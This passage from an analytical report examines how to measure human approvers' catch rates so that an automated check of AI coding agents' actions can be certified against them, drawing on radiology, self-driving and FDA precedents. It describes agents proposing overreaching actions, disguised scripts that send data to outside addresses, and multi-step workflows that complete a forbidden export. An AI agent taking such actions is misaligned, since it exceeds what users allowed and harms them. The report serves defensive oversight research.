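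The 34 participants who decided on every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions and caught the other 60%. They also approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Their catch rate looks less impressive given that false-alarm rate, which on the invented workload would mean nearly 12,000 wrongly blocked actions a month, against 800 for the candidate check.

Yan's experiment also had an automated condition, in which a model could allow an action or pass it to the participant. The model could not block anything, so this condition was not a rival to auto mode. It allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed on ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The 44 people in this group approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions they were shown in total, so they caught 54%. In both groups, people made the final decision on every overreaching action. If the model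 had blocked whatever it passed on, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, along with three of the eleven necessary ones.

Another 35 participants wrote their own standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead with each kind of action, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions referred to them. These included 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had already said the assistant should never take. Asking people what they would refuse is evidently a poor substitute for observing their decisions.

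Overreaching actions aren't necessarily dangerous, though. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but hardly anyone would mind it. Without that item, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. Some of those who approved the $12 travel insurance may have wanted it. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

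*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) has far more data, but from a less natural setting. Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and collected 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players knew throughout that threats were coming, and they caught about two thirds of them.

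Many of these catches came from players who also blocked many safe commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8%. They blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% approved everything. An average catch rate of two thirds therefore combines people who balanced catching threats against blocking safe commands very differently, and few of them could work that way all day.

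The catch rate also depended on the type of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, and 35% of commands that accessed things outside the task, such as stored passwords. The most-missed command was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever the project has saved under the name "analyze". 64.7% of players approved it, although the game's log showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

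### Why the rates run from 14% to two thirds

Some of the spread comes from the approval prompt itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send it to the auditor. The reviewer sees the right recipient and an ordinary filename, and so has no reason to refuse.

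Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, with 20 people using each of four prompts. The people who saw a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action caught 57%, and a full log of earlier steps together with the user's original instruction raised the figure to 68%. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the log but spelled out the combined effect of the steps, and the people who used it caught 76%. Because the groups were small, the last gain could be chance. From the first prompt to the fourth, false alarms rose from 8% to 14%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

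The table puts these results beside the others.

| Study | Share of requests that were dangerous | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted per session | 14% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the combined effect | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, person decides every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
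| Wauters | About 34% | 66% | No overall figure |

Anthropic's testers came last, but not because the dangerous commands they were shown were hard to spot, since those were supposed to be obvious. Players of Wauters's game caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands. Fatigue doesn't explain much of the gap either, because the testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions.

A better explanation is that Anthropic's testers weren't paying attention to the prompts, which interrupted their coding. In the other three studies, judging requests was the whole task, and between a third and a half of the requests deserved a refusal, so anyone who read a few learned that the next one was worth reading. Rare targets also raised the miss rate in laboratory searches and mammography clinics, but only to about 30%, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the testers' 86%. Their divided attention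 and the fact that they had nothing to lose presumably account for the rest, though no experiment has separated these causes for permission prompts.

The mix of threats can change a catch rate nearly as much as the setting can. If nine in ten threats in Wauters's game had been obviously destructive commands and the rest disguised scripts, players would have missed about 16% of them. With the proportions reversed, the same players, paying the same attention, would have missed about 48%.

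Some of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous. For example, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays the user's shell settings file. The command exposes passwords to the agent if the user keeps them in that file, but is otherwise harmless. A reference standard that treats the command as dangerous for everyone will count sensible approvals as misses.

### Conditions for a usable baseline

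A certifier who wants the typical approver's catch rate should measure the people whose approvals the check will replace, on their own projects, while they're busy with their usual work. These approvers should see the same prompt they see now, with the same amount of detail. An improved prompt may be a good idea, but testing with it wouldn't show how well approvers do with the current one.

Dangerous requests have to stay rare, and participants must not know that any are planted. The planted requests should fit the task and cover the dangers the organisation faces, including disguised ones, in about the right proportions. If nobody knows those proportions, it's better to report a catch rate for each type of danger than an average based on guessed proportions.

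Test prompts should also be spread across a session as they are in real use. Going by Anthropic's figures, approvers who receive half of their requests after the fiftieth prompt of a session would catch roughly 11% overall, while those who always stop early would catch about 17%. An organisation with short sessions therefore shouldn't use a baseline from one with long sessions, or the reverse.

People can sometimes stop an action after approving it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. The software should record whether someone who approves a planted request then hits the stop button, and how quickly. The timing matters because stopping the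 agent after five seconds may keep a long upload from finishing but won't restore a database it has already deleted.

Some people never see the prompt. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If a quarter of the example's dangerous actions came from sessions without prompts, and approvers caught 14% of the rest, the organisation would catch between 10 and 11 out of 100. The baseline can be either the 14%, which describes people who answer prompts, or the lower figure, which describes the organisation's current practice, as long as the certificate states which one it uses.

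Whatever the catch rate, the certifier should keep every planted request with the session around it and give the check the same material. Otherwise nobody can build the paired table, and a difference between the two catch rates could simply mean one side had easier cases.

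## Measuring an attentive expert

Planting requests in ordinary work measures the typical approver. To measure an attentive expert, a certifier has to create much better conditions and test people under them.

The experiments on permission prompts by Anthropic, Yan, Wauters, and Hossain and colleagues didn't measure how well an attentive expert can do. Hossain and colleagues came closest with their most informative prompt, but they were comparing prompts. The attentive expert's 95 catches in the invented example are therefore an assumption, and an organisation that wants a real figure will probably have to measure its own people.

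### Several readers, one set of cases

Radiology has the most developed method. In a multi-reader study, several radiologists independently judge the same images, and the researchers already know from biopsies and later check-ups which patients had the disease. Every reader sees every case, so no one can score better just by getting easier cases.

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 radiologists the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with confirmed breast cancer. The radiologists caught 84% of the cancers on average, with individual rates from 63% to 97%. They correctly cleared an average of 64% of the women without cancer, but individual rates ranged from 34% to 85%, so one radiologist would have called back two thirds of the healthy women for more tests.

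Records from ordinary practice show an even wider spread. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists whose catch rates ranged from 27% to 100%. Each read a different set of examinations, about 290 on average, so some of the extreme rates were probably due to luck. But catch rates varied a lot even among radiologists with similar false-alarm rates, which suggests that they differed in skill and not just in caution.

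In the invented example, nobody could carefully study all 200,000 of a month's actions. At two minutes each, that would take about 6,700 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 40 engineers. A certifier could instead mix the 100 dangerous actions with 900 harmless ones and give the same 1,000 to every expert, which would take each of them about 33 hours.

One action in ten would then be dangerous. That is far too many for measuring typical approvers, but it's less of a problem here because this baseline is supposed to describe someone watchful. But the high rate may also lead the experts to block more harmless actions, so the certifier has to report their false alarms along with the dangerous actions they catch.

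### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have defined expertise by job title, years of practice and caseload, and their results depend on the definition. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, grouped readers by seniority and then by weekly caseload. Radiologists with up to ten years in their posts had a catch rate of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees. Catch rates didn't differ significantly between the caseload groups, but readers with 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared only 59% of the normal cases, compared with 75% for those with 20 or fewer. Either difference could be a fluke, given so few readers and so many comparisons, but a certifier shouldn't assume that the busiest reviewers are the best.

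Another approach is to use an existing qualification. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes tests for automated lane-keeping that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering. The tests would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The equivalent for agent actions might be an engineer the organisation would trust to train other reviewers.

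The engineer also has to know the systems involved. A database specialist may see that a migration will lock a busy table, yet have no idea whether a network address belongs to the company. If dangerous actions come from several areas, the certifier can either recruit people who know all of them or send each action to someone who knows that area. Sending actions to specialists will probably produce a higher baseline, but that baseline is fair only if the organisation would do the same in practice.

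### How much time and information

Experts should have no time limit, but the software should record how long they take. If they need ten minutes per action to reach 95 catches, the organisation may decide that it would never have paid for that level of review.

Deciding what the experts may look at is harder. Auto mode's classifier couldn't determine whether the agent had looked up "job abc123" or made it up, but an engineer could check the job list. Giving the experts only the classifier's evidence tests whether people or software judge it better, while giving them their usual tools shows what the organisation would lose by replacing them.

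The second test is more useful for a certificate. An organisation that gives up expert review also loses the expert's ability to investigate, so the baseline should include that ability.

### One expert or a panel

Two or three experts can review each action, but someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose that three experts each catch 90% of dangerous actions and block 2% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The rule for combining their decisions makes an enormous difference:

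| Rule for blocking an action | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one expert objects | 99.9% | 5.9% |
| At least two object | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| All three object | 72.9% | Almost zero |

A well-disguised script may fool all three experts on a panel, so their mistakes are related. The certifier should therefore have the panel review the actions and count its results, rather than calculate them from the experts' individual scores. A panel is a sensible baseline only where the organisation has one or would set one up. Otherwise the check could fail for falling short of a level of care that nobody was going to provide.

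The experts in the baseline can't be the same people who decide which test actions are truly dangerous, because they would be graded against their own judgments and score close to 100%.

### Mean, median or best

Suppose the figure of 95 in the example came from seven senior engineers who each reviewed the same 100 dangerous actions. They caught 98, 97, 96, 95, 92, 80 and 58 of them. The candidate check caught 89.

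| Summary of the seven engineers | Catches out of 100 | Candidate check, with 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88 | Passes |
| Median | 95 | Fails |
| Best | 98 | Fails |

The mean shows what would happen if the organisation shared its approvals equally among these seven people. About 12 out of 100 dangerous actions would get through, compared with 11 for the check, so switching to the check would not let more through. The median is the middle engineer's result, and it would still be 95 if the weakest engineer had caught nothing.

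But the engineer who caught 58 may have been inattentive or not much of an expert. Without that person, the mean rises to 93 and the check fails. A certifier who can drop people after seeing the scores can therefore choose the verdict. The exclusion rule has to be set before the certifier sees the scores, and it should depend on something other than the catch rate, such as whether someone approved long scripts within two seconds.

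The best score is a poor baseline because it is partly luck. If all seven engineers had a true catch rate of 95%, their highest score would average about 98%, and with 28 engineers it would average about 99%. The baseline would rise just because more people took the test. If an organisation wants to compare the check with its best reviewer, it should pick that person using one set of actions and measure them on another. It should also confirm that the reviewer didn't earn the top score by blocking nearly everything.

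Neither the mean nor the median is precise with so few people. Because the seven scores are so far apart, the mean of 88 is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, so the check's one-point lead over it means very little. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the engineers, so the certifier would need more engineers to reduce it, and adding more test actions would barely help.

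Averaging experts' results also understates their skill when they are equally skilled but unequally cautious. On the earlier scale, where harmless actions average 0 and dangerous ones 3, an engineer who blocks anything above 0.5 catches 99% of dangerous actions and blocks 31% of harmless ones. A colleague who blocks only above 2.5 catches 69% and blocks 0.6%. Together they average an 84% catch rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, but either of them could catch about 98% at that false-alarm rate by moving their threshold.

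Mammography researchers deal with this by asking readers how suspicious each image is, instead of only asking for a yes or no. If engineers rated each action the same way, the certifier could estimate what each would catch at the check's false-alarm rate, then take the mean or median.

The mean is probably the best choice for most certificates, as long as the organisation would share the work among people like those tested. The certificate should still list each person's score, so that readers can see when the verdict depends on one person.

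### The laboratory and the clinic

Even a well-designed test may not show how experts perform at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier judged in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between individuals. An attentive-expert baseline measured in the laboratory could therefore be too low and make the software look better than it should.

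In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten expert readers in New South Wales, with a median of 19 years' experience, reread 200 of their own past cases. Contrary to earlier studies, the readers scored somewhat higher under test conditions than in their original reports, although for most individual readers the change was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in the earlier studies had done better in the clinic because they had help there that the test didn't provide, such as computer-aided diagnosis or extra images.

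However, the choice of cases could account for some of the improvement. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had originally caught and ten that the same reader had missed. This selection set the clinical catch rate at around 50%, and readers would probably catch a few more the next time even under the same conditions.

In some sessions, Soh and colleagues also withheld women's earlier mammograms, which show whether something has changed. The readers' decisions then differed more from the ones they had made in the clinic. When the earlier images were available, moving from the clinic to a laboratory made no significant difference. This suggests that the information available to readers matters more than where they work.

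An engineer who gets an unfamiliar command in a spreadsheet lacks context, much like a radiologist without the earlier images. The best place to test engineers is probably their usual workstation, with the project's history and files as they stood when the agent proposed the action. The certifier can also borrow the rereading method by including actions that the experts reviewed in real work months earlier, then checking whether they are stricter or more lenient the second time. The certifier should pick those actions at random, or at least not pick them because people made mistakes on them.

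### A trial against ordinary practice

A randomised trial avoids the artificial test. Researchers assign patients at random to one way of working or another and see what happens to them, rather than comparing readers on a set of old images.

The largest example of this in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious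 areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting interval cancers is a good way to measure misses because it includes those nobody noticed at the time.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
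| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they would accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than that of standard screening. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

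AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. The difference, roughly 82 interval cancers against 93, could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, and its higher catch rate, which was statistically significant, gives some reason to think it is better.

MASAI's baseline was radiologists' ordinary practice, with whatever tiredness and time pressure they had and no attempt to make them unusually attentive. Two specialists reading every image is still a much more demanding comparison than one distracted person clicking through prompts, so the standard set by "ordinary practice" can vary widely between fields.

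At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result applies to radiologists working with this AI and doesn't show that the AI could screen women safely without them. An organisation whose software will make the final decision alone can't rely on a trial of software that only assists a person.

A company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning coding sessions to expert approval or to the automated check, then counting the harm that followed. The difficulty is that a trial can take years. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published these results in January 2026. A coding agent and its check would change many times in three years, although a coding trial could probably be shorter because damage from a bad command usually shows up sooner than a missed cancer. A trial also exposes live systems to any harmful actions the weaker method approves, so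 it makes most sense to run one after the check has done well on recorded actions.

### A driver who never looks away

It would be hard to recruit a driver who never gets tired or distracted, so the self-driving car company Waymo simulates one. Its model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents an attentive driver in a conflict, a situation where someone has to brake or swerve urgently to avoid a crash. The model estimates when the driver would react, which depends on how the situation develops, and then how hard they would brake or steer.

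In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes that had happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated each crash once with the software and once with NIEON in place of a driver who had been responding to someone else's dangerous move, such as running a red light. The car got into a conflict in 16 of the simulations.

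| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The study included only conflicts that had ended in crashes, so the real drivers had prevented none of them. Waymo's software prevented 12, and NIEON, the attentive driver, prevented 10. The software therefore looks far better than the real drivers but only slightly better than an attentive one. A difference of two crashes is too small to establish a general advantage over NIEON, though the software had a lower risk of serious injury in all 16 conflicts. The paper first appeared in 2022, so its results describe an old version of the software.

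NIEON models only a driver's response to a conflict. Scanlon and colleagues explain that it starts with Waymo's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, then reacts in its own way. If Waymo's software approached a junction slowly, so did NIEON. This isolates the emergency response, but NIEON's 10 successes may be partly due to Waymo's careful driving beforehand. Waymo also gets no credit in the comparison for conflicts that its software avoided entirely.

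Average crash rates do include those avoided conflicts. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The human figures, which include drunk and distracted drivers, come from police reports for similar roads, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

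The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent serious injuries. It doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober driver who is paying attention. The NIEON result comes closer to that comparison, but it covers only the last few seconds before a crash in 16 simulated cases.

In June 2026, Waymo announced a more ambitious model called ReD, for Reference Driver. Waymo (2026) describes it as a benchmark for a careful, competent human. ReD simulates how a driver updates their beliefs about what other people on the road will do, and then chooses to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down before a conflict begins, so a comparison with ReD might cover more than emergency reactions. Because ReD is fully automated, Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

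Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published the underlying research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo, so the company had a large part in building the standard for judging its own product. But Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, which lets outsiders at least check how the simulated driver behaves.

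A modelled expert gives the same answer every time, and using one settles which human the software has to beat. *Collision avoidance testing* describes how Waymo has used NIEON to set a pass mark for its simulated tests. Someone could try to build a similar model of an attentive approver, but they would need records of attentive approvers' decisions. Asking a language model to play a careful engineer wouldn't replace those records, because nobody would know whether real careful engineers make the same decisions.

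### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have started to use an attentive human as a safety baseline. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

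The phrase is open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it. They could use a reference driver, such as a simulated one, or a list of a good driver's behaviours, and the guidance doesn't rank one above the other. A manufacturer would therefore have considerable freedom to choose the human its product has to match, but it would have to defend the choice.

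Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, that of a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport says this is higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk. Its draft principles say that any human data used for comparison should be sufficiently representative of drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". People in the department's public workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

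The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Self-driving cars have driven too little in Britain to produce reliable statistics, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The department instead proposes to judge vehicles mainly by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and maintaining control.

A certifier could write a similar list for approvals. For example, a careful reviewer opens a script before allowing it to run, and checks whether the user named the thing the agent is about to delete. Such a list helps in choosing and instructing the experts, but it shouldn't replace counting what they catch, because someone can read a script carefully and still miss the line that sends out a password. The department's reasons for avoiding numbers are also much weaker for an automated check, which a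 certifier can run on thousands of recorded actions before anyone relies on it.

### Reporting the baseline

AI developers often say little about the people they compare their models with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who criticize developers for describing models as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts when writing the standard, and they think much of it would suit other fields.

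Developers who follow STREAM describe who was in the human sample and how they recruited them, what scores those people got, how the human test differed from the AI's, and how they got people to perform as they did. For the seven engineers in the example, the entries might look like this:

| What to report | Entry in the certificate |
|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | Seven engineers, drawn by lot from 40 who maintain live systems |
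| Scores | Catches of 98, 97, 96, 95, 92, 80 and 58 out of 100, with each person's false alarms |
| Differences from the check's test | Engineers could open files and job lists, and the check could not |
| Conditions | Own workstation, no time limit, at most 50 actions in a sitting |

STREAM covers the quality of reporting only. A developer could fill in every entry truthfully and still have tested the wrong people.

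Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show why these details matter in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original report showed only that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors.

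One of those added comparisons was uneven because the experts taking a virology test had to pick out every correct answer, while the model only had to choose one. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on an early version of the easier format and 44% on the harder one, so format can matter as much as ability. A comparison on approvals could be uneven in the same way if engineers had to explain what was wrong with an action and the check only had to block it.

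Some organisations can't spare seven engineers for a week each. Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline explains why one wasn't feasible or appropriate and gives another point of comparison. For an automated check, this could be a fixed minimum catch rate.

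## Setting a fixed floor for the catch rate

An organisation can set a fixed floor without testing any approvers. It has to decide how many dangerous actions it can tolerate letting through, and then estimate how many will reach the check.

### From tolerable harm to a catch rate

Suppose N actions reach the check in a month and a share p of them, the prevalence, is dangerous. The check faces N × p dangerous actions. If the organisation can tolerate at most M misses in that month, the miss rate can be at most M / (N × p), and the floor is 100% minus that maximum. In the example, M is 2 and N × p is 200,000 × 0.0005, or 100, so the miss rate can be at most 2% and the floor is 98%.

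The limit of 2 should be based on the damage a miss does. For instance, an organisation that can absorb losses of $20,000 a month, and expects an average miss to cost $10,000, can accept 2 misses a month.

The floor also depends on whether 2 a month is an average or a ceiling. A check that misses 2% of dangerous actions lets through 2 a month on average, but 3 or more in about one month out of three. To stay at or below 2 in 95% of months, the average would have to be about 0.8, which raises the floor to 99.2%.

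A single limit treats a deleted branch that someone can restore the same as a leak of customer data. The organisation can instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm (again with invented figures):

| Kind of harm | Example | Dangerous actions per month | Tolerable misses | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting a branch that a colleague can restore | 70 | 7 a month | 90% |
| Costly | Taking a live service down for an afternoon | 25 | 1 a month | 96% |
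| Irreversible | Sending customer data to an outsider | 5 | 1 in five years | 99.7% |

These limits allow about 8 misses a month, four times as many as before, but they rule out a check that lets through two leaks of customer data every month, which could pass under the single 98% floor. If the organisation also cares about the total, it can keep the overall limit of 2 misses a month alongside the other three.

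Suppose the candidate check's 89 catches consist of 65 reversible, 20 costly and 4 irreversible actions. It catches 93% of the reversible actions, which meets the first floor, but only 80% of the costly ones and 80% of the irreversible ones, well below the other two floors. The strictest floor is also the hardest to verify, since showing a 99.7% catch rate takes about 900 irreversible test cases with no misses.

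### When nobody knows the prevalence

The floor depends heavily on p, which is usually the least certain number in the formula. With 200,000 actions and a limit of 2 misses a month, it moves like this:

| Prevalence | Dangerous actions per month | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 10 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 90% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 99.8% |

The candidate check, which catches 89% of dangerous actions, would pass if no more than 18 of them arrived each month. The floor rises when the total number of actions grows, just as it does when a larger share of them is dangerous.

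An organisation will badly underestimate prevalence if it uses the obvious method of counting the dangerous actions its approvers have refused. In the example, it will count 14 a month, because the approvers missed the other 86. The formula then gives a floor of 86%, and the candidate check passes. The more dangerous actions the approvers miss, the lower this method sets the floor for their replacement.

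A better way is to have experts examine a random sample of all actions, including the approved ones. But a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 5 dangerous actions. If the experts found exactly 5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32 to 233 dangerous actions a month, which would put the floor between 94% and 99%. A cautious certifier would use 99%.

Some medical standards limit the risk that remains after a negative result instead of setting a catch rate. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of tests that rule out a blood clot in the lungs. Fewer than 3% of the patients such a test clears should have a clot within three months, because that is the risk after the best existing test. This kind of limit doesn't work when danger is rare. On the invented workload,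 a check that allowed everything would meet a 3% limit, because the risk per allowed action would be only 0.05%.

### The eye-screening precedent

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it had allowed to diagnose patients without a clinician reading the image. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The trial behind the decision had numerical targets, fixed in advance, for both missed cases and false alarms.

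Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices to test an AI system called IDx-DR. Specialist photographers took a second, better set of images, which three readers at an independent centre graded as the reference standard. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and IDx-DR caught 173 of them.

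| | Catch rate (sensitivity) | Healthy people correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result, after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The paper reports that IDx-DR exceeded its 85% target. The measured catch rate did, but the interval around it extended below 85%, and the true rate could plausibly have been 82%. The trial established only that the true rate was above 75%, so citing IDx-DR as a device with a proven 85% floor overstates the evidence. The catch rate was still 80.7% when the researchers assumed that IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people for whom the centre had no usable grading.

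The reasons for the 85% and 82.5% targets are hard to find. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, attributes them to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements", so the number of people the company expected to recruit influenced the targets. Abràmoff and colleagues trace both figures to a requirement that sensitivity and specificity exceed 80% in the population. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, add that clinical experts from around the world settled on 80% in a process led by the FDA. None of these explanations is based on how much vision loss would be tolerable.

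The targets didn't come from human performance either. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against the same grading scale. If the FDA had used the lower figures as a baseline for typical practice, a device that missed more than half of the cases could have passed.

The FDA could reasonably tolerate some misses because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients should come back for another screening. If misses in two successive screenings were independent, IDx-DR would miss the same patient twice less than 2% of the time, though an eye that is hard to read once may well be hard to read again. An automated check has only one chance to stop an agent from sending out a password. A floor of 85% may therefore be reasonable for a slow disease but far too low for irreversible actions.

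Later devices of the same type had different floors. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) reproduces the filing for a rival product, whose goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed the goal, a much stricter test than IDx-DR's. AEYE-DS caught 53 of 57 cases, or 93%, and passed with a lower end of 83.3%. A version that used two images per eye fell slightly short on specificity. According to Innolitics, the applicant argued in the filing that this "does not involve any risks" because the catch rate was high. That may be right, but a target isn't really a floor if the applicant can explain away a miss after seeing the results.

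The maker of another device, iPredict-DR, used thresholds of 80% for both measures, according to a copy of its trial registration on Syfrah. The FDA (2026) cleared that device in July. An updated IDx-DR didn't have to meet a new floor. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) lists its acceptance criterion as substantial equivalence to the earlier version, which the company tested on data from the original trial.

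Researchers have also borrowed the numbers for different problems. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* used the same 75% and 77.5% limits for other retinal diseases. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* used 80% for both measures to judge software that looks for hazards in patients' messages, and cited IDx-DR as the precedent. Such a limit was acceptable for IDx-DR because a missed case could be caught at the next year's screening, but a patient who writes about chest pain can't wait that long.

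A floor also has to cover cases where the software gives no answer. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers counted patients without usable images. An automated check can time out, so its certificate should state whether the action runs when that happens.

### How process safety credits people and machines

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries set floors with much the same arithmetic as the harm budget. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without safeguards, and the company can accept one overflow in 1,000 years. The tank's safeguards together may then fail only once in every 1,000 times they are needed. In layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, engineers divide this thousandfold reduction in risk among the separate safeguards. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*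 explains that one credit stands for a failure probability of 0.1, or a tenfold reduction in risk.

A person who responds to an alarm is normally credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a company that claims a reduction of up to that much can manage the alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function. A company that claims more has to manage everything from the sensor to the valve as a safety instrumented system, under a more demanding standard. The rule limits what a company can claim without meeting that standard. It doesn't assume that no person can do better, since the operator may still be part of the safety instrumented system.

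That standard, IEC 61511, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels according to how often they fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

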